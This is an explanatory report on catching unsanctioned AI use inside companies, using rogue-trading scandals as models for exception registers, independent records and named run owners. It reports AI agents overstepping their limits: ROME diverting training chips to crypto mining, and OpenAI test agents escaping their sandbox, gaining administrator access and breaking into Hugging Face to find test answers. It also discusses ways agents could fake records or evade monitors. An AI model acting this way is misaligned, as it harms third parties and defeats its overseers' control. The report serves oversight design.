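Approving routine requests in advance also helps. If an agent sends an engineer 40 requests a day and 38 are to read files in its own project, the engineer is more likely to read the other two once those 38 no longer need individual approval.

Caps on spending and access are easier to enforce, because software can stop a run when it has used $500 of computing time or refuse a login to a customer database. But if the company caps only each run, an engineer can start ten $500 runs and spend $5,000 on one task. The company therefore also needs caps for each owner and project, much as UBS had separate limits for the day and overnight.

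When software enforces a cap, people can exceed it only by changing a setting, so the company has to monitor changes to settings as well as breaches. The setting that switched off the biology classifiers for Anthropic's contractors left no record of a breach, because the limit was no longer in force.

### Safeguards switched off for a test

Testers sometimes have good reason to remove a safeguard. If a model's filters block every attempted cyberattack, an evaluator learns how well the filters work but not what the model could do without them. The model's unfiltered abilities matter too, because someone might bypass the filters.

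The danger of a waiver often comes from its combination with another one. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 runs, open internet access and missing cyber filters would each have been safer without the other. The person who approves a waiver should therefore see every other waiver that applies to the same runs. It also helps to ask what replaces the missing safeguard, such as someone watching the network traffic live or a list of the only sites agents may download tools from.

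Waivers should also expire automatically. Engineers rarely notice an unnecessary permission, because everything keeps working, but they notice a missing one within minutes. Anyone who still needs the waiver can ask for it again.

### Laboratories that changed their own thresholds

Some limits, such as capability thresholds, apply to the AI company itself. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the company has said it will require stronger safeguards. The company sets the threshold, tests its own model against it and decides what follows, so it is in roughly the same position as the CIO.

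Anthropic changed such a limit in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* ties safeguards to what a model can do, and one level, ASL-3, requires the company to protect model weights against theft. On 14 May Anthropic narrowed the standard so that its protections no longer had to withstand theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later it announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed the protections but objected to weakening the standard just before the company had to meet it. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, since stopping a trusted insider is extremely difficult. But the timing makes it hard to know whether Anthropic would have made the same change without a model awaiting release, and the employees it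 excluded have the kind of insider access that rogue traders had.

Version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, went further and dropped the commitment in earlier versions that Anthropic would pause unilaterally if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It also separated what the company would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic gave three main reasons: tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company could hardly achieve the strongest safeguards by itself. The new version also added regular public reports on risk.

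These reasons are plausible, and Anthropic published them, so outsiders could argue with the decision. JPMorgan's investors had no such chance in January 2012. But NAB's managers could have given a reason close to the first one, that the measurement was unreliable. Poor measurement justifies replacing a threshold with a better one, but it is a weak argument for accepting more risk in the meantime.

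OpenAI tried to set the terms for an exception in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated that April, allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Critics can fairly worry that this lets the least careful company lead others to lower their standards. The conditions give outsiders something to check, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

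None of these changes is unsanctioned use, because an employee who follows the new policy has permission. Monitoring of staff will not reveal a problem with the policy itself. Somebody outside the chain of command has to compare the new policy with the old one and ask why the company changed it when it did.

### What an exceptions register should hold

An exceptions register lists every permission to exceed a limit. The table shows an invented entry for a laboratory that wants to test a model without its cyber filters.

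| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit | Cyber filters stay on in all internal runs |
| Exception | Filters off for 40 evaluation runs |
| Requested by | Head of the evaluation team |
| Approved by, and under which rule | Head of security, who may waive filters for up to seven days |
| Reason | To measure what the model can do at full strength |
| Other exceptions on the same runs | Internet access, for downloading tools |
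| Replacement safeguard | Downloads from an approved list only; one person watches the traffic |
| Start and end | Monday 09:00 to Friday 18:00, with automatic expiry |
| Result | Filters back on, confirmed by someone outside the evaluation team |

The system should record the time of approval automatically. If someone discovers late that a limit was exceeded, the excess should be logged as a breach, along with the decision to tolerate or reverse it. UBS could have recorded its $200 million position this way on the day Adoboli mentioned it. His manager could still have congratulated him, but would also have had to give a reason for the decision.

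The company should also record permanent increases and changes in measurement in the same register. For about a month after a change in measurement, it should calculate the figure by both the old and new methods. Had JPMorgan done this, its managers would have seen $132 million next to $66 million and had to ask which was right. A laboratory that replaces a test for dangerous capabilities can likewise run both the old and new tests on the new model and publish both results.

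Someone senior to the approver also needs to see the totals. A useful rule is to send the third exception to the same limit within a month to a more senior person, who must enforce the limit, change it, or explain in writing why neither is necessary. At NAB, this would have taken the decision away from the joint head of foreign exchange after two approvals. Three is arbitrary, and a busy research team may need a higher number, but the company should choose the number before the breaches begin.

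### Rigid limits and workarounds

Researchers will object, with some justification, that strict limits drive people to evade them. Slow approvals tempt people to share logins, and strict punishment can encourage concealment. NAB promised "zero tolerance" after its losses, which is reasonable if it means that every breach gets a response. But if every breach brings discipline, a trader who exceeds a limit by accident has a reason to hide it. Adoboli was a criminal, but banks should encourage other traders to ask, as he did, before holding too much overnight.

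The remedy is to approve legitimate exceptions quickly. A team leader could approve spending up to 20% above a cap for one day, and the head of research would have to answer larger requests within two hours. If a team uses the extra 20% almost every day, its cap is probably too low and the company should raise it openly. If NAB had done this, the remaining breaches would have been few enough to investigate.

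Some limits should have no quick exceptions. Running out of computing budget delays an experiment, and granting more usually risks nothing worse than a larger bill. But a team leader should not be able to approve switching off the logs, however urgent the experiment, because that removes the evidence anyone would need to judge whether the exception was wise.

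## Checking activity against records its author cannot change

A limit is only useful if the figure staff compare with it is true. Kerviel's manager properly checked the desk's net position against its limit, but Kerviel's fictitious trades had made that position false. The bank also had records of deposits and cash payments that Kerviel could not alter. At an AI company, an engineer or agent can write anything in a project description or a summary of finished work, but they normally cannot alter a chip's usage meter, the firewall's log or a cloud provider's bill.

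### What a fictitious trade cannot change

In the earlier example, a trader with a €10 million limit bought 2,000 futures contracts and invented a sale to offset them, so the bank's books show a net position of zero. But the clearing house still demands a deposit of €10 million, at €5,000 a contract, because its records include the 2,000 real contracts and not the invented sale. The authorised hedge of 100 contracts needed only €500,000, so the deposit is twenty times what the trader's authorised work required.

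The bank has to compare the deposit with the trader's job to see this. If the back office only checks that the clearing house has charged the right amount for 2,000 contracts, it will find no discrepancy, because the trader bought them and recorded them correctly. Société Générale's back office ran a similar check, comparing its futures records with its clearing broker's. That check produced only one of the 74 alerts about Kerviel.

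The record also has to reach the reviewer directly from its source, unlike the exchange rates that passed through Rusnak's computer at Allfirst.

### Kerviel's share of the deposits

Société Générale cleared its trades on EUREX, a German-based derivatives exchange, through the Frankfurt office of its brokerage subsidiary, FIMAT. The bank covered most of the required deposits with bonds. From April 2007, Kerviel's main trading account accounted for an average of a quarter of the net deposits that his 1,365-person division had to provide to FIMAT Frankfurt. In early November its share reached 60%, Société Générale's inspectors found.

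FIMAT sent the bank a daily statement with a separate figure for each account. The team that received it had to find enough bonds to cover the total. The team never analysed the accounts individually and did not know that one of them was used only for Kerviel's main trading account.

In January 2008 the bank began to run short of bonds for these deposits. Between 1 and 18 January the back office made up the difference with five cash payments of more than €500 million each. It had made only one such payment in all of 2007. The procedures set no amount above which someone had to ask why the bank needed the money.

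A monthly spreadsheet also divided the cost of financing the deposits among the trading accounts, and Kerviel's main account was charged about 10% of it. The spreadsheet went only to the executive five levels above him, not to the two managers immediately above him, who could have recognised the account and seen that the cost was too high for his work. One of those two managers got access in February 2008, after the bank had discovered the fraud.

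Margin calls, the daily payments that cover losses on open contracts, were harder to use because the back office made one payment a day to each clearing firm for all the bank's traders together. Inspectors later compared the payments to FIMAT Frankfurt with the cash due on Kerviel's futures. They found no direct correlation for the period before mid-January 2008, even though they knew which positions to look for. Watching the total more closely would therefore have achieved little. FIMAT supplied a daily breakdown by account, but nobody was responsible for analysing it.

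Kerviel's direct manager received a forecast of each account's cash balance every morning. From early June to late July 2007, Kerviel's main account had an average shortfall of about €1 billion, and at the end of December it had a surplus of €1.3 billion. An account used for similar products in Germany had an average shortfall of €110 million that year. But accounts on neighbouring desks also passed €1.3 billion, so the amount was suspicious only to someone who knew what Kerviel was supposed to be trading.

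This forecast was weaker evidence than FIMAT's statements because it mixed loans, share purchases and trading profits, and relied partly on trades that the traders could still amend or cancel. But on 31 July the division's treasurer told the manager two levels above Kerviel about two loans of €500 million each for Kerviel's main account, which were a much simpler clue. The manager asked Kerviel only whether he needed to renew them. Kerviel said he no longer did, because of a repayment on a client's product.

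The inspectors concluded that a thorough analysis of these cash figures "might have" exposed the fraud. A large deposit is not proof of fraud by itself, since an honest arbitrage trader can hold large positions that offset each other. But it would have given the bank a good reason to ask who had taken the other side of Kerviel's hedge, and to phone them.

### Questions from the exchange and the broker

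In November 2007 EUREX sent Société Générale two letters about Kerviel's trading. In one question, EUREX mentioned that he had bought 6,000 futures on the DAX, the main German share index, within two hours. Those contracts were worth nearly €1.2 billion, more than nine times his desk's limit on its net position. The purchase could have been one side of a legitimate hedge, but Kerviel's direct manager did not look into it. None of Kerviel's other superiors knew about the letters.

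The bank's compliance department obtained Kerviel's explanations and tried to verify them by passing them to this manager. The explanations only partly answered some of the questions. They also contradicted EUREX about whether he had been betting on a rise or a fall. EUREX was wrong on that point, but the 6,000 contracts still needed explaining. An outsider sees only part of what a trader does and will often get something wrong, which makes the complaint easy to dismiss. In December the bank offered EUREX a conference call to make sure it had answered everything, and EUREX did not reply.

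FIMAT had also noticed a rapid rise in income at one of the desks Kerviel used, so in November it opened an internal investigation into whether the trades complied with regulations. The investigators suggested examining the increase together with Société Générale. FIMAT's managers thought this premature because the investigation was unfinished, and it was still unfinished when the bank discovered the fraud in January. They were reluctant to raise suspicions about an important customer before they had the facts, but Société Générale had many of the facts they were missing. They could have asked the bank, without accusing anyone, whether it expected this much trading.

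### The money Barings sent to Singapore

Barings could have seen from total funding, without a breakdown by account, that Leeson's business was using far too much money. Immediately before the collapse, its funding of the Singapore subsidiary had reached twice the capital of the whole group, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. Managers had set no limit on this funding. London sent the money without independently checking the requests or trying to match them to known trading positions, according to Clarke's statement in Hansard.

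Managers in London generally believed they were lending to clients to fund the clients' own trades. If so, Barings had lent clients more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral, and its credit committee had never formally reviewed the loans. Somebody could easily have tested this explanation by asking for a list of the clients and writing to the largest ones to confirm what they owed.

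The other explanation, that arbitrage required a lot of money, had a similar weakness. Both exchanges require deposits, so even honest arbitrage ties up cash, but any losses Barings paid to cover in Singapore should have been matched by gains in Osaka. Comparing the two was harder because Barings ran the business through four subsidiaries, which it treated sometimes as clients and sometimes as part of the firm.

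London could also have used the margin payments to check whether Leeson was following instructions. The Independent reported, from the findings of Singapore's inspectors, that a London committee told him to reduce his positions in Japanese share and bond futures but did nothing to ensure that he complied. Smaller positions require smaller deposits, and Baring Securities already received details of his margin calls every day.

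The Singapore exchange made its own comparison and, on 5 January 1995, asked Barings about a $100 million discrepancy in the margin payments on account 88888, according to The Independent. It got no satisfactory explanation, so on 11 January, about six weeks before Barings collapsed, it wrote to Simon Jones, the manager who had assured the auditors that Leeson would give up his back-office duties.

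### Independent records at an AI company

To use such records, an AI company first needs to record what it has approved. It can do this in a run register, which lists each approved agent run with its owner, purpose, permissions and end date. The company can then compare the register with records that neither the owner nor the agent writes, such as a count of accelerator-hours. An accelerator-hour is one hour of work by an accelerator, a chip that runs or trains AI models.

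| Record | Who should keep it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | The team that runs the computing cluster | Hours that no registered run explains |
| Network traffic | The security team | Outside connections from a run approved without internet access |
| Credentials | The team that issues logins and keys | A key still in use after its run should have ended |
| Cloud bills | The cloud provider | Charges for machines that no project has registered |
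| Complaints | People outside the company | A time and internet address that match one of the company's runs |

Accelerator-hours are the closest equivalent to margin, because a model uses them whatever purpose anyone records for the work. Cloud bills are more independent, since another company produces them, but a monthly bill may arrive weeks after the use it covers. Leeson lost most of the money in eight weeks, so a company also needs its own daily meter, which it can check against the bill.

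Credentials are useful only if the company knows who holds each one. At Société Générale, Kerviel's main trading account had its own separate FIMAT account, but the people who saw its figures did not know it was his. An AI company that gives many agents the same key has a worse problem, because nobody can later tell from the key which agent did what. Giving each run its own key solves this, as long as the register records which key belongs to which run.

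Firms that only buy AI services have fewer of these records. The insurance company whose claims handler used a personal chatbot account receives no bill for it. The company's network logs may still show an office computer sending data to the chatbot's provider, unless the handler used a personal phone.

### Illustration: 8,000 missing hours

Suppose a company's cluster meters record 1,000,000 accelerator-hours in a week, and its registered runs account for 992,000 of them. An operations manager might reasonably attribute the 0.8% gap to crashed jobs and maintenance. The company then makes the same comparison for each team and finds that the whole gap comes from one team.

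| | Metered hours | Hours explained by the register | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster | 1,000,000 | 992,000 | 8,000 (0.8%) |
| One team | 20,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 (40%) |
| All other teams | 980,000 | 980,000 | 0 |

Eight thousand accelerator-hours in a week equals about 48 accelerators running day and night. There may be an innocent reason, such as a job that crashed on Monday and kept its chips reserved until Sunday. Before asking the team, a reviewer can check the cluster's own records to see whether those chips were busy and whose login started the job.

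In practice, every team would have small gaps in both directions. Suppose the other teams had registered 985,000 hours but used only 980,000, perhaps because somebody cancelled a run. Their 5,000 unused hours would offset most of the missing 8,000, leaving a gap of 3,000 hours, or 0.3%, for the whole cluster. The company therefore has to compare each team's figures before adding them up, and should question unused hours as well as missing ones.

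It also needs more than a percentage threshold, which would let larger teams hide more hours. If it investigates only gaps above 5%, a team that uses 20,000 hours can hide 1,000, or about six accelerators for the week, while a team that uses 300,000 can hide 15,000, nearly twice the gap in the example. A second threshold in hours, such as 2,000 for any team, would limit how much large teams could hide.

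Someone who knows about the comparison can defeat it by registering a false run. If the team invents an 8,000-hour experiment, its records will balance, as Kerviel's did once he had entered a fictitious matching sale. Two precautions make this harder. Owners should register a run's expected hours before it starts, in a system that records the time of registration, and a reviewer should occasionally pick a registered run and ask to see its output. An experiment that used 8,000 hours should have left results, or at least evidence that it failed.

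### The firewall alert about ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, includes a case in which an independent record revealed what an agent was doing. The researchers were training ROME, a model that carries out programming and other tasks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. According to the paper, firewall alerts were the first sign of trouble, and measurements of training progress had given no such warning.

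Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their system data and the records of ROME's training. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and they could see in the model's logs that it had started the actions responsible. The agent had not been prompted to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it. It had diverted some of its training accelerators to mining, which raised the project's costs.

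The firewall showed that traffic had left the servers but not why, and the training records contained the actions but had not prompted anyone to look. By matching the two, the researchers replaced their first theory, an outside attack, with a better one. The paper does not report how much computing power ROME diverted, so it is hard to judge whether a usage meter would also have caught the mining. Comparing total hours with a register would probably have missed it, because the accelerators belonged to an approved training job. The researchers would have needed to notice that the job was making less progress than it should have for the hours it used.

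### How two companies traced the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 its security software, which uses language models to separate real warnings from routine noise, connected several signals that together pointed to an intruder. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the intrusion in hours, a task that would usually have taken days.

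The company had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack data. It switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download, and ran it on its own computers. An AI laboratory investigating its own agents could have the same problem if it relies on another developer's model, so it should test its review tools on realistic records before it needs them.

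On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack. The agents came from OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking ability in an approved test. They had got out of the test environment and gone looking for the answers to the test.

OpenAI did not know this either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials, and staff began to investigate. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When they warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials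 because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

This was reconciliation between two companies, and the match was convincing because neither could have written the other's records. But the match came late. The agents had broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. After the announcement on the 16th, OpenAI could have searched its network logs for connections to Hugging Face. AI companies constantly download from the site, so a general search would have returned mostly ordinary traffic. Searching only for connections from tests that were supposed to have no internet access would have been much more revealing.

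OpenAI had earlier signals of its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents. The leaders who handled the incident in July did not see the significance of those messages. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and decided they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports this decision.

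On 4 July the agents used an internal software service so heavily that it failed. The responders found that somebody had gained administrator access, so they took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents were back on the internet. Many runs had shared one key to that service, which OpenAI withdrew from new runs after the failure. Separate keys and a usage meter for each run might have shown earlier which agents were causing the unusual load.

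OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Stopping the test then would have prevented the intrusion. However, OpenAI improved its retrospective monitoring already knowing what had happened, so success on this incident is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June staff established that the scanning came from an approved test, which identified the run's owner but did not show whether the run was allowed to scan.

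### Misuse that leaves no gap

The Hugging Face intrusion would also have been hard to find by counting accelerator-hours. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used a substantial amount of computing power looking for a way onto the internet, but they did so during an approved evaluation. A register would have listed the run and its owner and accounted for every hour.

Comparing actual with expected hours for each task might have helped. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had correctly solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages were among those 198. Agents that reasoned for an exceptionally long time drove most of the activity. When an agent spends unusual effort on a task that no model has solved, it is reasonable to check what it is trying, but the effort is weak evidence of misconduct because hard tasks also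 take honest agents a long time.

Some misuse needs hardly any computing power. An executive who asks an unreleased model fifty questions about a secret takeover might use less than one accelerator-hour, which is under a millionth of the week's total in the example above. No practical threshold would detect that. A login record could show that the executive used the model, but someone would have to read the questions or know that the executive had no approved project to see that the use was unsanctioned. The researcher who writes software for a friend's start-up is just as hard to find if the hours can be recorded under a large approved project.

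Complaints will not reliably fill these gaps, because outsiders may not realise that an AI model was involved, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A month without complaints is therefore weak evidence that there was no unsanctioned use. A company should still make it easy to complain and have somebody search the logs for the time and address in each complaint.

A capable agent may also be able to change a record that its owner cannot. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. If a cluster holds both the usage meter and its only log, an agent with administrator access might be able to edit both. The meter's readings should therefore go straight to a separate system, as the logs of agents' work should, over a connection that can add entries but cannot alter old ones. If the readings suddenly stop, someone should investigate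 as promptly as they would after an alert.

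## Who is responsible for noticing

An independent record helps only if somebody has the job of reading it. Large banks usually assign such jobs through a model called the three lines of defence. The first line, managers and operations staff, deals with risks as they arise. The second line, staff in risk, compliance and finance, checks the first line's work. The third line, internal audit, reports to the board of directors, so the board does not depend entirely on what managers choose to tell it.

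*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey in which 75% of the internal auditors who knew the three lines of defense framework said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the framework reduces risk. UBS had all three lines in 2011, and all three missed Adoboli's fraud.

### UBS's managers and operations staff

Until April 2011, Adoboli's supervisor sat close to the desk in London. The desk then joined a new division, and a manager in the United States took over. UBS planned to move the desk's support staff and systems in phases before September, but had not finished when it discovered the losses. FINMA found that nobody had made specific arrangements to hand over the monitoring.

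Supervisors relied on software that collected warnings and reports about each desk. The report on cancelled, amended and late trades in exchange-traded funds, one of the desk's main products, kept going to the former supervisor in London. He acknowledged the warnings he received, though he was no longer responsible for the desk, so anyone checking would have concluded that a supervisor had seen them. The equivalent report for futures, on which Adoboli lost most of the money, did not work until 26 August, and after that the software sent it only to the traders on the desk.

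FINMA says that an important control report, perhaps the same futures report, did not appear for several months and nobody noticed. This is easy to miss, because a supervisor who receives no report of late trades may assume there were none.

The botched handover explains only part of the failure. UBS's investigator found that Adoboli had been hiding unauthorised trades since December 2008, long before the move, though in much smaller amounts. The new supervisor also received some warnings. On 8 August he learned that Adoboli had booked real futures trades late, which had caused breaks. He told the operations division that he had spoken to Adoboli, who would sort out the positions that day, but he did not ask how they had arisen.

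On 19 August the supervisor heard about internal futures trades that had only one side. UBS's software let traders enter "internal" as the counterparty without naming the desk that had supposedly taken the other side. Adoboli said he had been too busy to enter some fund trades and had used futures as stand-ins. His managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable, but they did not properly investigate.

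The operations division saw its job as helping traders clear breaks. One of the one-sided trades appeared in its daily reconciliation from mid-July until Adoboli reversed it in August. A junior employee accepted his explanation, and because the break had disappeared, nobody told Product Control, the team that checked profits and losses. Operations staff could also flag items for the supervisor, but they appear not to have done so, even though the software was generating many alerts.

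The FCA notice suggests two reasons for their attitude. Some middle-office staff hoped to become traders, which may have made them reluctant to challenge the desk. Junior staff also expected this desk to produce a lot of breaks, so a few more did not seem worth reporting. Most breaks are genuine mistakes, and clearing them quickly is useful. But UBS designed its management reports mainly to improve efficiency, and clearing a break quickly looks efficient even if the explanation is false.

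### UBS's finance department

Product Control at UBS could "suspend" an item, temporarily leaving it out of a desk's profit and loss, for example when a late booking made the day's figure misleading. During August 2011, Adoboli requested suspensions worth $1.6 billion, and a junior product controller did not adequately challenge them or pass them to a superior. Until 18 August, the daily profit report did not list suspensions separately, which made their size harder for anyone else to see.

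The desk's net position was limited to $100 million during the day, and the suspensions were sixteen times that. Large offsetting trades could in principle explain the difference, but the amount should still have prompted someone to ask for evidence from outside the desk.

Product Control also checked the balance sheet every month. In the check for July, it found a break of 209 million Swiss francs on Adoboli's desk, and the break was still open at the deadline on 11 August. It reached senior managers on 19 August. On 24 August UBS formally asked Adoboli to explain it, and a risk committee in the finance department concluded that no money was at risk. He cleared the break a week later, and operations confirmed on 1 September that the positions were flat. UBS discovered the fraud on 14 September.

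In this case, staff did escalate the problem. But the committee could do little with its extra authority without better evidence than the junior staff had, such as confirmation from whoever had supposedly taken the other side of the trades.

### UBS's internal auditors

UBS's risk department reviewed the danger of rogue trading in 2008, after Kerviel's fraud. In June 2010, internal auditors found two weaknesses that mattered the following year. Desk supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed, and the bank had no effective procedure for delegating supervision when a supervisor was away.

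The auditors rated these problems as medium risk, so they did not report them to the board's risk and audit committees. UBS's rules also let them close medium-risk findings on the basis of documents, without testing whether the fix worked. The auditors were satisfied that all the problems had been resolved. They could have run a simple test by sending each supervisor a dummy alert and asking what it contained. They would have had to repeat the test after the desk moved in April 2011.

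In July 2011, a more serious issue was raised about who should check that the alert software was receiving complete data. Managers in the trading and operations divisions had until 31 December to agree on who would do this, but police arrested Adoboli in September.

### The Société Générale desk without a manager

Kerviel built up his first €5.5 billion of hidden futures during the eleven weeks in early 2007 when his desk had no direct manager. The manager one level higher did not arrange temporary supervision. The desk's most senior trader signed off on most of the monthly earnings without checking them effectively, and nobody used the desk's position-monitoring tool or its cash-flow statements.

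By the end of June, three months after a new manager filled the vacancy, the hidden position was €28 billion. The new manager had no specific knowledge of trading, and his superior, who knew this, gave him no written instructions before November. Société Générale's inspectors concluded that he would have detected the fraud if he had regularly checked the database of the day's trades. He told them he trusted his traders to answer questions.

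### Nobody had to combine the warnings

In August 2011, the UBS desk's former supervisor was receiving reports of late fund trades, and its new supervisor knew that some futures trades had no counterparty. Operations staff could see that the desk's records repeatedly failed to match. Product Control had the requests for $1.6 billion of suspensions. FINMA concluded that UBS's control functions did not combine their information into an overall picture.

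Each of Adoboli's excuses was plausible by itself, since traders do get busy and make booking errors. It was much less plausible that one trader was making so many innocent mistakes, some worth hundreds of millions of dollars, in several parts of the bank at once. To notice this, one person needed to see all the excuses and be responsible for considering them together.

Adding another department would not necessarily have helped, because people check less carefully when they expect somebody else to check too. Schuett quotes one criticism of the three lines: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

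### A named owner for every agent run

An AI company can begin by giving every agent run a human owner who knows what the run is for, receives its alerts and can stop it. The owner should be one person, because a warning sent to a team's shared mailbox can easily go unanswered. A deputy should take over during holidays. But the owner should not have the final say on alerts about the run, just as Kerviel should not have signed off his own earnings.

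Suppose a company has 2,000 employees and 5,000 long-running agents, and 15% of the employees leave or change teams each year. Those 300 people have an average of 2.5 agents each, so 750 agents a year need a new owner, or about 14 a week. If 5% of these handovers fail, almost 40 more agents a year will have nobody supervising them.

The safest default is to stop an agent on its owner's last day unless a new owner has accepted it. The new owner should explain in a sentence or two what the agent does and then respond to a test alert. The company needs to check who responded, because at UBS the wrong person kept acknowledging the warnings. If an agent cannot safely be stopped, the owner's manager should take it over until someone else accepts it.

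Listing an agent's owner in a register does little good if the owner lacks the time or knowledge to supervise the agent. If one researcher owns 400 active agents, the company should assume that nobody is watching most of them. The company can group routine agents that do the same job with the same permissions, limit how many groups one person may own, and occasionally ask owners what a randomly chosen agent did that week.

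The company also needs to notice when monitoring stops. Every monitor could send a daily count of the runs it checked and the alerts it raised, even when it raised none. If the count does not arrive, or drops sharply, for example from 20,000 runs to 300, the system should alert someone outside the team that maintains the monitor. A similar check at UBS would have revealed the missing report within a day.

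### One team that can see every use

Owners see only their own agents, so the company also needs a central team that can see all internal use, including evaluations and the work of contractors and outside partners, which are easy to overlook. The Internal Deployment Team, one of the two oversight bodies that Stix and colleagues propose, could do this work. Its most important duty in detecting unsanctioned use would be to compare warnings from different sources.

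If the security team sees an agent scanning the network, the computing team notices unusually heavy use and an evaluator finds strange messages, one person should know all three facts. OpenAI had similar signals in the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

Such a team would know about secret projects and see private conversations between staff and AI models, which would make it a tempting target for spies. The company can reduce this risk by initially showing the team only each run's owner, purpose, computing use and alerts, and by requiring two people to agree before anyone opens a full transcript. The team also needs a direct route to the board, since it might have to report the chief executive. Other employees may stop looking for problems once a central team exists, so the company should keep individual owners' duties in writing.

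### When agents in a team ignore a problem

Agents can also leave problems to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. It tested five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the software tasks, each team's project manager divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders each completed one.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, so the total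 was at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose how much of one to give up for the other.

Teams of agents usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by one agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to balance getting page views against limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one team task therefore don't reliably predict its results on another.

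The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for the others to handle. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. They tended to stay within their own subtask even when they saw harm that a single agent would have dealt with.

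The table shows how much different arrangements improved on an ordinary team in the sepsis task, averaged across the models. The last column shows the share of that improvement statistically accounted for by testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 84% |
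| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The specification was a document in which the project manager set out the safety requirements for everyone. It hardly changed how often agents tested or noticed harm, so it probably worked by making their decisions more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers asked them to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder in the sepsis task that it was personally responsible for safety.

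Combining a lead with a specification was also the most reliable arrangement for the news recommender, although Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below a single agent. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects such as evading sanctions. An independent ethics lead helped Opus 4.1 teams, which had shown a clear gap. Most other models had smaller gaps to begin with.

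The evidence for this explanation has limits. The model that labelled the sepsis transcripts was given each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. The link between these behaviours and the safety gap was also much weaker in the news task, where it was consistent only for Opus 4.7. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the study tested only that company's models. The study also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, but a team that missed more sepsis cases also saved money, as the task had asked.

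Still, the results suggest that a company running teams of agents should make one agent responsible for checking the finished work rather than rely on telling them all to be careful. Even if that agent can change every other file, it should not be able to change the logs. A human owner should remain responsible for the team, because the lead agent is usually another copy of the same model.

### Internal audit for AI developers

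Schuett's proposal for AI companies puts research and product managers, up to the executives responsible for those areas, in the first line of defense. So the head of a research project cannot leave its risks to the safety department. The second and third lines would do much the same work as in a bank.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for internal auditors partly because board members work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief auditor can tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of a risk. Auditors could also check whether a company follows its own safety policy when doing so is expensive, and give employees somewhere to report misconduct outside the normal chain of command. Based on public information at the time, frontier developers did not seem to have an internal audit function.

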